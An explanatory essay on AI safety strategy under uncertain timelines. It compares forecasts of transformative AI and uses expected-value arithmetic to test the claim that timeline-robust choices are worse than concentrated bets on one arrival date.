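# Are AI safety choices that suit every timeline mediocre in all of them?

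## What is a timeline-robust choice?

A timeline-robust choice is a piece of AI safety work that does fairly well whenever very powerful AI arrives, whether that is next year or in the 2040s. AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and it includes technical research, law and policy, and training people for both. Most of this work has to be ready before the systems it concerns exist, and nobody knows when that will be. Researchers still have to choose projects and funders still have to choose grantees, and many advisers tell them to prefer work that would be useful across the whole range of dates.

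The event that sets the deadline has several names. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term that usually means a machine about as capable as people at most mental work. Forecasters set different thresholds for these events, so a forecast means little unless the reader knows which threshold it uses.

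### Timelines, and how wide they are

People who work on AI use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over when advanced AI will arrive, with some chance assigned to each year. Short timelines put most of the probability within the next few years, while long timelines put most of it decades away.

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast shows why a single year is not enough to describe a timeline. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, described it in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought. The most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then, because the distribution has a long right tail. His median, the date by which he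 gave a 50% chance, was 2030. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, leaving a 10% chance on either side. Ord notes that someone told "4 years" would hear something like "between 3 and 5", a far narrower range.

Kokotajlo has a reputation for early dates, and Ord's own distribution is later and wider. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a figure in April 2026 in the organisation's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published odds that appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts from a panel rather than one person.

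| Forecaster | Source | Date | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | The Decoder | May 2026 | An AI system trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Redwood Research | April 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Forethought | March 2026 | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
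| Ord | Forethought | March 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, given that this happens before 2100 |

Greenblatt gave more of his forecast in a reply to Ord's essay, with a probability of about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. Some of that gap is real disagreement, and some arises because they are forecasting different events. Greenblatt and Clark are forecasting when machines inside AI companies will be able to do the research that improves machines. Transformative AI might follow within months, or it might take years if the computing power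 for experiments turns out to be the bottleneck.

The panel's 2050 needs even more care. The institute asked how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they will agree if they do. Agreement could come well after AGI itself, which would make the answer later. But the answer also leaves out every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, which makes it earlier. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on AI predictions, gives the panel's demanding definition of AGI as a system that outperforms experts in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody can say what would make the prediction true.

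Ord's threshold is vague too, and he has defended that. One reader objected that his milestones (AI able to take over, half of all people permanently unemployable, the rate of technological progress doubled) could arrive years apart, and that people would argue about whether each had happened. Ord agreed, but replied that planners want to know the deadline for their work to have its effect. He said that with a precise milestone such as "99% of current fully remote jobs", they would still have to forecast how it relates to that deadline. He seems to be right when it comes to choosing among projects, though the vagueness makes his median hard to check against anyone else's.

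Several of these figures have moved since March. In April, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that an AI company would keep using even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and both men's medians for AI at the level of top experts moved about a year and a half earlier. The 2030 figure in Ord's essay is out of date. In August, a reader put Kokotajlo's median for that milestone less than two and a half years away, and Lifland did not dispute this in his reply.

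The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down. On that condition, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A planner who thinks a slowdown is possible should expect somewhat later dates.

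In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord kept his median at 2038 but said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. Wiblin's own forecast shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026. But in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) still finds people in the industry who expect superintelligence in 2028 and others who think it is 15, 20 or 25 years off. He traces the split to four questions that the year's evidence did not settle, and someone unsure about all four has little basis for naming a single year. It is unclear how many of a human researcher's skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, and whether some crucial abilities, such as original insight, are mostly missing from current models and hard to train. Companies have trained models intensively on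 tasks that a computer can check automatically, like coding, but outsiders don't know how far the gains spill over to messier work. Automated research might also speed progress up twofold or twentyfold, depending on how scarce computing power is.

### Expected value and the kinds of choice

A wide timeline matters to a decision because of the way it enters the sum. Call each possible arrival date, with the circumstances that go with it, a world. The expected value of a choice is the probability of each world times the value the choice achieves in it, added up over all the worlds:

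$$EV(a) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,V(a,w)$$

where *a* is the choice, *p(w)* the probability of world *w*, and *V(a,w)* the good that *a* does there. Suppose a project does 10 units of good if AI arrives before 2030 and 2 units if it arrives later (the numbers are invented). With a 30% chance of early arrival its expected value is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Raise the chance to 40% and the figure becomes 5.2, though nobody has touched the project.

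That project is a specialised choice, an option designed for one arrival date that does poorly on others. A realistic example is a team that spends a year building monitoring tools for the coding agents one company runs today. If transformative AI grows out of those agents in 2028, it is hard to think of more useful work. By 2045 the agents will be long gone, and probably most of the tools too. A choice can also be specialised for a late date. A new doctoral programme in AI safety would produce its first graduates in five or six years, so it would do almost nothing to help if transformative AI arrived in 2028, but it might help a great deal if the date were 2045.

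A timeline-robust choice is useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or decades from now. For example, an institute that tests each new AI model for dangerous abilities can catch problems in next year's models, and its staff and methods should still be worth having in 2040. But probably nobody would call it the best emergency measure for 2028 or the best investment for 2045.

A funder could instead give half the budget to the monitoring team and half to the doctoral programme. This is a split portfolio, which divides resources among choices specialised for different dates. Giving everything to the monitoring team would be a concentrated bet.

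People often confuse the timeline-robust choice with the split portfolio, because both give the funder some results whenever AGI arrives. With the institute, all of the money funds work that is middling on every timeline, whereas with the split, half funds work that is excellent for the timeline that occurs and the other half achieves little. Writers add to the confusion by using "robust" for both. The summary of Ord's interview with Wiblin, for instance, recommends "a portfolio of work robust to AGI arriving both next year or after 2040". Here "robust" describes the portfolio as a whole, while each project inside it may suit only a single date.

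### Ord's case for broad timelines

In the Forethought essay, Ord advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields have looked at the evidence and reached very different dates. Someone with a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that a peer who disagrees has judged the evidence better, but between equals that happens about half the time. His second reason is that the experts are themselves less sure than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each gave a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three would be reasonable.

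The second reason is harder to reject. The first depends on who counts as a peer, and Greenblatt, who accepts that timelines should be broad, says that deferring to other experts makes his distribution only a bit wider and his median correspondingly later. There is also reason to trust some forecasters less than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it and that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it the most. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 estimate somewhat earlier, but only a weak reason to drop the late dates, because 18 months of fast progress do not settle Wiblin's four questions.

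Ord then considers how to plan under such broad uncertainty. Kokotajlo's March distribution implied a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A planner who treated the next term as certain because it is the most likely would ignore 65% of the probability, and could neither hedge against early arrival nor use the extra time if AI came late. Ord also warns officials against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear as well, because it probably won't clear before the event.

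Ord uses "hedging" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do much more of it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone past hedging into betting on an early date, because he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. They would then be likely to neglect work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, doing foundational research, training students or rising through a government department. Ord says he isn't sure of this, because it is hard to know all the work being done.

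One commenter on the essay accepted broad timelines but rejected this part, arguing that the community hedges badly against AI arriving early. In the commenter's view, too many people are trying to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), which is less likely to succeed the sooner AI comes, and too few are trying to delay AI. The commenter added that many others study problems besides alignment on the assumption that there will be time, and had seen almost no research reports on how those problems would be solved if there were not.

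Neither Ord nor the commenter counts projects or money, so both claims are informed impressions. They may also be compatible. Ord describes the date people talk about and aim at, while the commenter asks whether the work would help if AI arrived on that date. A field could easily focus on 2028 and still put most of its effort into things that won't be ready by then.

Ord's argument applies to planners who treat a likely date as certain, but not to someone who knows the date is uncertain, expects to be wrong more often than not, and still bets everything on one date because the work would do so much good if that date were right. That person objects that work chosen because it does fairly well on every arrival date will do less good on each date than work designed for it. They conclude that a concentrated bet on the most likely date, or on the date where effort achieves most, would do more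 good in expectation, even after counting the worlds in which the bet fails.

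## Why might robust choices be mediocre, and would that make them worse?

Michelle Ma published a version of the objection in June 2025, in *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to the pseudonymous blogger titotal. Titotal had criticized the forecasting model behind *AI 2027* in detail and advised people to make plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI. Ma accepted the technical criticism but doubted the advice, at least for people who work on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that steer AI development). Ma wrote that robust plans might not exist in that field, and that if they did, "they might not be particularly good plans in any world".

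Ma gives the example of choosing a career. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might go into state-level policy, or ally with the current administration, as soon as possible. Someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise in industry or at a federal institution, or do high-level research that pays off later. Ma thinks someone who tries to hedge between these paths will probably end up "pretty suboptimal in both worlds", and compares this to a corner solution in economics, where the best plan lies at one extreme.

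### The objection as an argument

Written out with its premises, the objection is:

1. For every plausible arrival date, some specialised choice would do more good than the timeline-robust choice.
2. A choice that is best on no date has a lower expected value than some specialised choice.
3. A planner should take the choice with the highest expected value.
4. Therefore a planner should reject the timeline-robust choice and bet on a specialised one.

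Premise 1 is usually true. Someone who knew when AI would arrive could still pick the robust choice, so the best choice for a known date is always at least as good. Normally it is better, because the planner can drop everything that would come too late or be out of date by then. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives examples. Detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready now look most valuable if AI arrives soon, while outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. It can be hard to tell which timelines an option suits. Ma lists state-level policy as work for short timelines, whereas Forethought lists support for candidates for state office under longer ones, because those candidates need time to rise to more influential posts.

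Sometimes the same work will be the best available on several dates, and the objection doesn't apply. Where premise 1 does hold, it also holds for almost any other choice people make without knowing the date, so it is weak evidence that a particular choice is bad.

Most people in this debate accept Premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes maximising expected utility as the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty, though it also discusses rival theories that allow for risk aversion. An objector would gain little by switching to one of those, because a planner who dislikes risk has, if anything, more reason to like a choice that helps on every date.

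That leaves premise 2, and it is false.

### The three-date example

Suppose transformative AI will arrive in 2027, 2035 or 2045, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. (Forethought uses the same three years for its scenarios, but the probabilities and payoffs are invented.) Each date has a specialised choice that does 10 units of good if AI arrives then and 1 unit otherwise. A timeline-robust choice does 6 units whenever AI arrives. A funder could also divide the money equally among the three specialised choices.

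| Choice | AI in 2027 (probability 0.3) | AI in 2035 (0.4) | AI in 2045 (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised for 2027 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Specialised for 2035 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Specialised for 2045 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Equal split among the three | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Timeline-robust | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The choice specialised for 2035 has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6. The other two specialised choices each have an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. On any date, the equal split has a third of its money in the right place, so its value is (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4.

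A choice that is best on no date may or may not have the highest expected value. On every date, some specialised choice beats the robust choice 10 to 6, yet the robust choice has the highest expected value in the table. Some specialised choice also beats the split on every date, and the split's expected value of 4 is lower than the best specialised choice's 4.6.

The funder has to choose without knowing the date, and the best specialised choice is then worth 4.6, less than the robust choice's 6. The objection seems convincing because it is natural to compare the 6 with the 10, but a specialised choice is worth 10 only if its date turns out to be right.

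The objection also resembles the sure-thing principle in decision theory, but the principle doesn't support it. In the encyclopedia's version, if you can't influence whether an event happens, and you ought to choose A both supposing that it happens and supposing that it doesn't, then you ought to choose A. A planner might consider AI arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2045, decide that they should avoid the robust choice in each case, and conclude that they should avoid it. But the principle applies only when the same option is best in every case, and "avoid the robust choice" stands for a different specialised choice on each date.

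If one specialised choice *a* did better than the robust choice *r* on every date, the reasoning would be sound. The difference between their expected values is

$$EV(a) - EV(r) = \sum_w p(w)\,[V(a,w) - V(r,w)]$$

and every bracket in the sum would be positive. In the three-date example, each specialised choice has one positive bracket (10 − 6 = 4) and two negative ones (1 − 6 = −5).

Philosophers have known for decades that the right choice can be one that is certain not to have the best outcome. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Frank Jackson's 1991 case of Jill, a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In the encyclopedia's version, a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, so the expected utility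 is 90 for A and 0 for each of B and C. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do more good.

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) uses a case with the same structure. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and rescuers have enough sandbags to keep floodwater out of only one. All ten miners live if the rescuers block the right shaft, all ten die if they block the wrong one, and one dies if they block neither. With the two shafts equally likely, five miners die on average if the rescuers block one, so they should block neither.

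These cases refute premise 2, but they don't show whether a funder should prefer robust AI safety work, because their numbers so heavily favour the safe option. Drug A is worth 90 and a cure 100, while a wrong guess kills the patient. Suppose the wrong drug did nothing and partial relief were worth only 40. A guess between B and C would then be worth 50 on average, so Jill should guess. For AI safety, the choice depends on whether the robust options are more like a drug worth 90 or one worth 40.

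### Why a split does no better than its best part

The equal split came out behind the best specialised choice, and this was no accident of the numbers. Suppose a funder gives a share *x*<sub>i</sub> of the budget to each choice *a*<sub>i</sub>, with the shares adding up to 1. Suppose too that returns are constant, so that half the money buys half the results. The expected value of the split is then

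$$EV(\text{split}) = \sum_w p(w) \sum_i x_i\,V(a_i,w) = \sum_i x_i\,EV(a_i) \le \max_i EV(a_i)$$

The middle step only reorders the addition. It shows that the split's expected value is a weighted average of its parts' expected values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. For the equal split, the average is (3.7 + 4.6 + 3.7) / 3 = 4. Each tenth of the budget that the funder moves from the 2035 choice to either of the others lowers the expected value by 0.09 units. A split matches its best part only if all its parts have the same expected value.

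Landsburg (1997) made this argument about charity in *Giving your all*, saying that someone who plans to give to both CARE and the American Cancer Society should pick one. *A Mathematical Explanation of Why Charity Donations Shouldn’t Be Diversified* sets out a special case of the argument, under the rule that a donor should give only where the next dollar does the most good. The conclusion depends on constant returns. As *Philanthropic diversification* points out, a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can have diminishing returns, and then the last dollar may do more good elsewhere.

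The proof also applies to a mix that includes the robust choice. If the robust choice is worth 6 and the best specialised choice 4.6, a funder with constant returns should put everything into the robust choice, and adding a specialised project as insurance would lower the total. So the proof counts against splitting funds, but it doesn't favour either specialised or robust work.

The equal split does 4 units of good on every date. A robust choice could have the same results, so the two are easy to confuse. Much of the objection's appeal probably comes from that confusion, because with constant returns a split really can't beat the best single bet. Ma's hedging policy worker may be an example of a split, if hedging means spending part of a career in state policy and part at a federal institution.

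### How good does a robust choice have to be?

Let *s* be what a specialised choice achieves on its own date, *w* what it achieves on the others, and *p* the probability of its date. A robust choice that achieves *r* on every date has the higher expected value when

$$r > ps + (1-p)w$$

The robust choice has to pass this test against the strongest specialised choice. In the three-date example, that is the bet on 2035, which sets the threshold at 4.6. The robust choice is ahead by 1.4 if *r* = 6 and by 0.4 if *r* = 5. If *r* = 4, the objection succeeds, because the robust choice is 0.6 behind the bet on 2035, though it still beats the bets on 2027 and 2045, at 3.7 each. If *r* = 3, it is behind all three.

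So in this example, a robust choice can be less than half as good as the right specialised choice on every date and still be the one to pick. It's fair to call 5 out of 10 mediocre, but that isn't a reason to reject the robust choice.

The threshold rises with the probability of the favoured date. The table keeps *s* at 10 and *w* at 1. (A higher *w* would also raise the threshold, since a specialised choice would then lose less by missing its date.)

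| Probability of the best specialised choice's date | Threshold | Robust choice with r = 4 | Robust choice with r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.25 | Ahead | Ahead |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | Behind | Ahead |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | Behind | Behind |
| 0.8 | 8.2 | Behind | Behind |

Rearranging the formula shows how confident a bettor needs to be. The specialised choice is better when *p* is greater than (*r* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*). This threshold is 5/9, or about 56%, against a robust choice worth 6, and a third against one worth 4. With three possible dates, at least one must have a probability of a third or more, so a robust choice worth 4 can at best tie with the specialised choice for the most likely date.

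Here *p* is the probability that AI arrives at a time when the specialised choice works well. That window may be narrow or very wide, and need not be a single calendar year. A project that depends on who is in the White House might suit only one presidential term. Kokotajlo's March distribution put 35% on the next term, the most likely one, so with the payoffs given above, the threshold would be only 4.15. A book can have a much wider window. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reckons that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he gives a one-in-five chance to transformative AI arriving sooner. The book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would have with no deadline. If it does 10 units of good when it is in time and none when it is late, then to beat it a robust alternative has to do more than 8 units whenever AI arrives.

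Broad timelines are therefore bad for choices with narrow windows, but do little harm to a choice that will work at any time after the early 2030s. Ord, a leading advocate of broad timelines, guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. His reason is that people's best options are often several times better than their second-best. By this guess, a project can be the right choice even if it would be useless were AI to arrive early. He also says that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, which can count against slow projects more than the risk of finishing too late.

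Nobody has measured *r* for real projects, and the 6 in the example could as easily have been a 3. Ma can be understood as claiming that *r* is low in AI governance, and the failure of premise 2 doesn't affect that claim. Ma also says that the best allocation depends on the payoffs in different futures and on how likely those futures are, which is what the formula requires. But Ma's example has only two worlds, short and long, which helps the objection. One of them must have a probability of at least a half, so with payoffs of 10 and 1 the threshold can't be lower than 5.5. If "long" covers both 2035 and 2045, and different work suits each, no single choice earns 10 in both, and the threshold falls.

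### Two different bets

Some people who recommend a concentrated bet would back the most likely date. Others would back the date with the highest product of probability and impact, where impact is the good the work would do if that date were correct.

In the three-date example, betting on the most likely date and betting on the date with the highest product of probability and value both pick 2035, because every specialised choice achieves 10 on its own date. Now suppose the choice for 2027 would achieve 20, perhaps because so few other people will be ready by then. Its expected value becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7, which beats the robust choice's 6. The most likely date is still 2035, and a bet on it is still worth 4.6. But 2027 now has the highest product, at 0.3 × 20 = 6 against 0.4 × 10 = 4 for 2035. An argument that refutes betting on the most likely date may therefore not refute betting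 on the date with the highest product.

The extra impact has to be quite large, though. The 2027 choice overtakes the 2035 choice once it achieves more than 13 on its own date, but it doesn't overtake the robust choice until it achieves about 17.7. Between those two values, 2027 is the best date to bet on, but the robust choice is still better.

There seems to be little case for backing the most likely date just because it is the most likely. That makes sense when impact is the same on every date, but otherwise it ignores the differences in impact. The encyclopedia rejects a similar rule, that you should do whatever is most likely to be best. Jill would never prescribe drug A under that rule, because drug A has no chance of being the best.

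Forethought distinguishes the probability of a scenario from its leverage, which is the expected impact of a strategy if that scenario occurs. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, largely because he believes effort achieves more in those scenarios. He is betting on probability multiplied by leverage, and this bet depends on estimates of leverage that other people dispute.

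A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, considers another way of choosing. Its author gives more weight in planning to the futures in which humanity survives, and since survival probably requires extra time, this makes the author's working timelines longer. Several commenters objected. One proposed weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives then, multiplied by the difference you could make in that year. Another gave a formula for the case where the planner knows only the probability *p(t)* that AGI arrives in year *t* and the probability *d(t)* of catastrophe if it does:

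$$\text{weight}(t) = p(t)\,[d(t) - d(t)^2]$$

The bracket is largest when the chance of catastrophe is 50%, where it equals 0.25. At either 10% or 90% it is 0.09. The commenter thinks your help matters little in a world that is nearly sure to turn out well, and that you have most influence where the outcome is most uncertain. If AGI in 2035 had a probability of 0.4 and a 10% chance of catastrophe, its weight would be 0.036. If AGI in 2027 had a probability of 0.3 and a 50% chance of catastrophe, its weight would be 0.075, about twice as much, though 2035 is the likelier date. The bracket is only a crude stand-in for influence. It would be exact if a given amount of effort shifted the log-odds of catastrophe equally whichever year AGI arrived, but nobody has shown that it does.

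### Kidd's procedure

Ryan Kidd, who advises people entering the field, turned the bet on the product into a set of instructions in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, written around 2023. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option at which some quantity is largest.) Kidd had met many newcomers who adopted short timelines and immediately dropped everything for research that might pay off within a few years, although some of them lacked the skills to contribute much that soon. He suggests that they:

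1. Write down their credences (subjective probabilities) for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. Work towards the plan with the highest impact, weighted by their credence in its date.

For a student with the credences and payoffs of the three-date example, the weighted impacts are 3, 4 and 3, so the student should follow the plan for the middle date. The procedure is not inherently biased towards early dates. For someone with no research experience who would achieve little by 2027, it may well lead to a PhD.

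Kidd says he based the model on a few hours' thought and wrote the post in 30 minutes. Still, two things are missing from the procedure as written. The second step lists only plans that would be best if the date were certain. A robust plan worth 6 on every date isn't the best plan for any of them, so it is left off the list, and the student ends up with a plan worth 4.6.

Kidd partly fixes this. The "~" in his title stands for "approximately", and he suggests that people who are averse to risk blend elements of the three plans or choose a plan with some impact in all three scenarios. But the student in the example should choose the robust plan even if they aren't averse to risk, because 6 is more than 4.6. The kind of blend also matters. With constant returns, splitting the week among three plans can't do better than the best of the three. To do better, the blend has to include work that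 is useful for several dates at once.

The other omission is the value that a plan earns on dates it wasn't made for. On the most literal reading, the last step only multiplies a plan's impact on its own date by the credence in that date. This does no harm in the original example, because every specialised choice earns the same 1 unit elsewhere. But suppose the plan for 2027 is to join an existing research team, and the experience would still be worth 5 units in 2035 and 2 in 2045. The plan's expected value is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.6, compared with 4.6 for the 2035 plan. Under the literal procedure, the 2035 plan would still rank higher, by 4 to 3.

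Filling in the whole table fixes both faults. The student should estimate what each plan would achieve on every date, and add rows for plans that aren't ideal for any date. Taking the maximum is then sound, and is premise 3 of the objection.

One commenter on the post, who put most of their probability within five years, asked why Kidd hadn't used 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd answered that his dates were a good default spread given opinion in the community, and that people were free to choose others. Another commenter imagined someone who would have eight times more impact on a long timeline but thinks a short one is seven times more likely. Under the procedure, this person should work as if timelines were long, and the commenter worried about the strain of doing that while believing a short timeline is more likely. The narrow margin between eight and seven seems a bigger worry to me, because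 hardly anyone can estimate their own impact that precisely, so the next revision could reverse the recommendation.

A third commenter pointed out that the plan you follow affects how much you learn. Someone certain of the date has no use for evidence about timelines, or about how well they would do in scenarios they have ruled out. Plans that produce such evidence therefore tend to look worthless at the second step, even though someone uncertain might want them most. Kidd advises people to revisit their plans often, but the commenter noted that this achieves little if the plan brings in no new information.

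Another suggestion was to compare policies that span several periods, such as working on the early date first and changing course if nothing has happened by 2027. The three-date example leaves these out because it assumes the decision is final. Suppose the student follows the 2027 plan, switches when the year passes without transformative AI, and then achieves 7 on whichever later date is correct, a little less than someone who prepared for it from the start. The policy is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 7 = 7.9, which is more than any option in the original table, including the robust choice. The order matters because a student who starts with the 2035 plan will be too late to switch if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

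How realistic the 7 is depends on the kind of work. A commenter on LessWrong said that someone who focuses on 2030 may be postponing work on 2040 rather than neglecting it. Forethought partly agrees, but warns that some work for long timelines suffers if it is delayed. A student can probably put off a PhD for two years and lose little. The same delay seems more harmful to building an AI safety community in China, which Forethought expects to take a long time and to matter most if AI comes late.

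## Which arrival date would a concentrated bet back?

A planner placing a concentrated bet has to estimate how likely each arrival date is and how much leverage their work would have if that date were correct. Forecasters have published many probabilities, but estimates of leverage are rare. Oscar Delaney makes the same complaint in *What timelines to act on*, then lists reasons for favouring early and late dates without putting numbers on them. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill attempted some numbers in January 2026, in the Forethought note with scenarios for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

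### Reasons to back an early date

Greenblatt, in his comment on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, and Delaney both argue that if AI arrives within a couple of years, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them counts for more. Delaney adds that most of the world doesn't take a near-term intelligence explosion (a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI) very seriously, which gives outsized influence to the people who do.

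How much this matters depends on how fast the field grows. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety researchers and funders belong, at 10–25% a year. A field growing at that rate would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If each doubling of total effort did the same amount of good, a day's work in 2035 would do between a half and a sixth as much good as one in 2027. But growth also gives the community more people and money in 2035, and if it grew as fast as everyone else, its total influence wouldn't fall. Neglect is therefore a stronger reason for one person with fixed working hours than for a fund or a movement that can grow.

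The argument also assumes that people aren't already crowding into work for early dates, but Ord suspects they are. Delaney would like someone to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline.

Early dates are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Ord's essay illustrates this by contrasting 2028 with 2035, although he uses the contrast to argue for taking late dates seriously. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies will be familiar. By 2035, a burst bubble may have wiped out today's leading AI companies, China may have overtaken the West in chips or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment may have transformed public opinion about AI. This uncertainty is a good reason not to draft detailed policy for 2035 now, but a weaker reason not to train researchers,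 who would be useful in many versions of 2035.

Greenblatt also thinks planning for an early date makes people less prone to bias, because they can think in "near mode", about concrete and familiar circumstances. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Ord grants that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. Greenblatt expects such work to stay useful if AI comes late, and Delaney thinks switching from early plans to late ones is easier than the reverse.

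Greenblatt's remaining reason is that early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most work achieves more in dangerous worlds. Delaney argues that if the overall chance of catastrophe is fairly low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, so the median catastrophic world might be at the 20th percentile of arrival dates. With the probabilities from the three-date example, if the chance of catastrophe were 30% for arrival in 2027, 5% for 2035 and 2% for 2045, the overall chance would be 11.6%, and arrival in 2027 would account for 78% of it.

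### Reasons to back a later date

Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely can accept that early arrival is more dangerous and still back a late date. They may expect humanity to survive mainly if AI arrives late, and so do more good by improving the odds in that case. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs".

In *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, for example, the author is roughly 99% confident of doom if Anthropic begins recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) within a year, but puts the chance of such an early start at only 10–20%. The author therefore plans for the worlds where there is still something to gain. The author and their partner sold their OpenAI shares partly because, if they are alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares will probably be worthless by then, for one reason or another.

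The LessWrong formula weights each date by *p*(*d* − *d*²), where *p* is the date's probability and *d* is the chance of catastrophe if that date is correct. The table applies the formula to the three-date probabilities and invented chances of catastrophe to show how far views about risk can move the best date.

| | AI in 2027 | AI in 2035 | AI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist's chance of catastrophe | 30% | 5% | 2% |
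| Optimist's weight | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Pessimist's chance of catastrophe | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Pessimist's weight | 0.003 | 0.036 | 0.063 |

Both planners think early arrival is the most dangerous, yet the optimist would bet on 2027 and the pessimist on 2045. Greenblatt acknowledges that his argument depends on his views about risk. The disagreement about which date to back is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, and better forecasts of the date wouldn't settle it.

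Delaney's other reasons for later dates concern what people can get done. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some work has to happen in sequence, such as certain international agreements, and some grows exponentially, such as a social movement. Ord's example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in 17 years, and he reckons they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But he chose a successful example, and someone starting an organisation today can't count on similar growth.

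Politics might also favour betting on later dates. Delaney says that planning for longer timelines may be more promising for anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules. Ord expects that the longer AI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace companies at the frontier. Mass unemployment could also make slowing AI popular with voters. But openings like these are hard to plan for, and they lack the predictability that Greenblatt and Delaney value in early dates.

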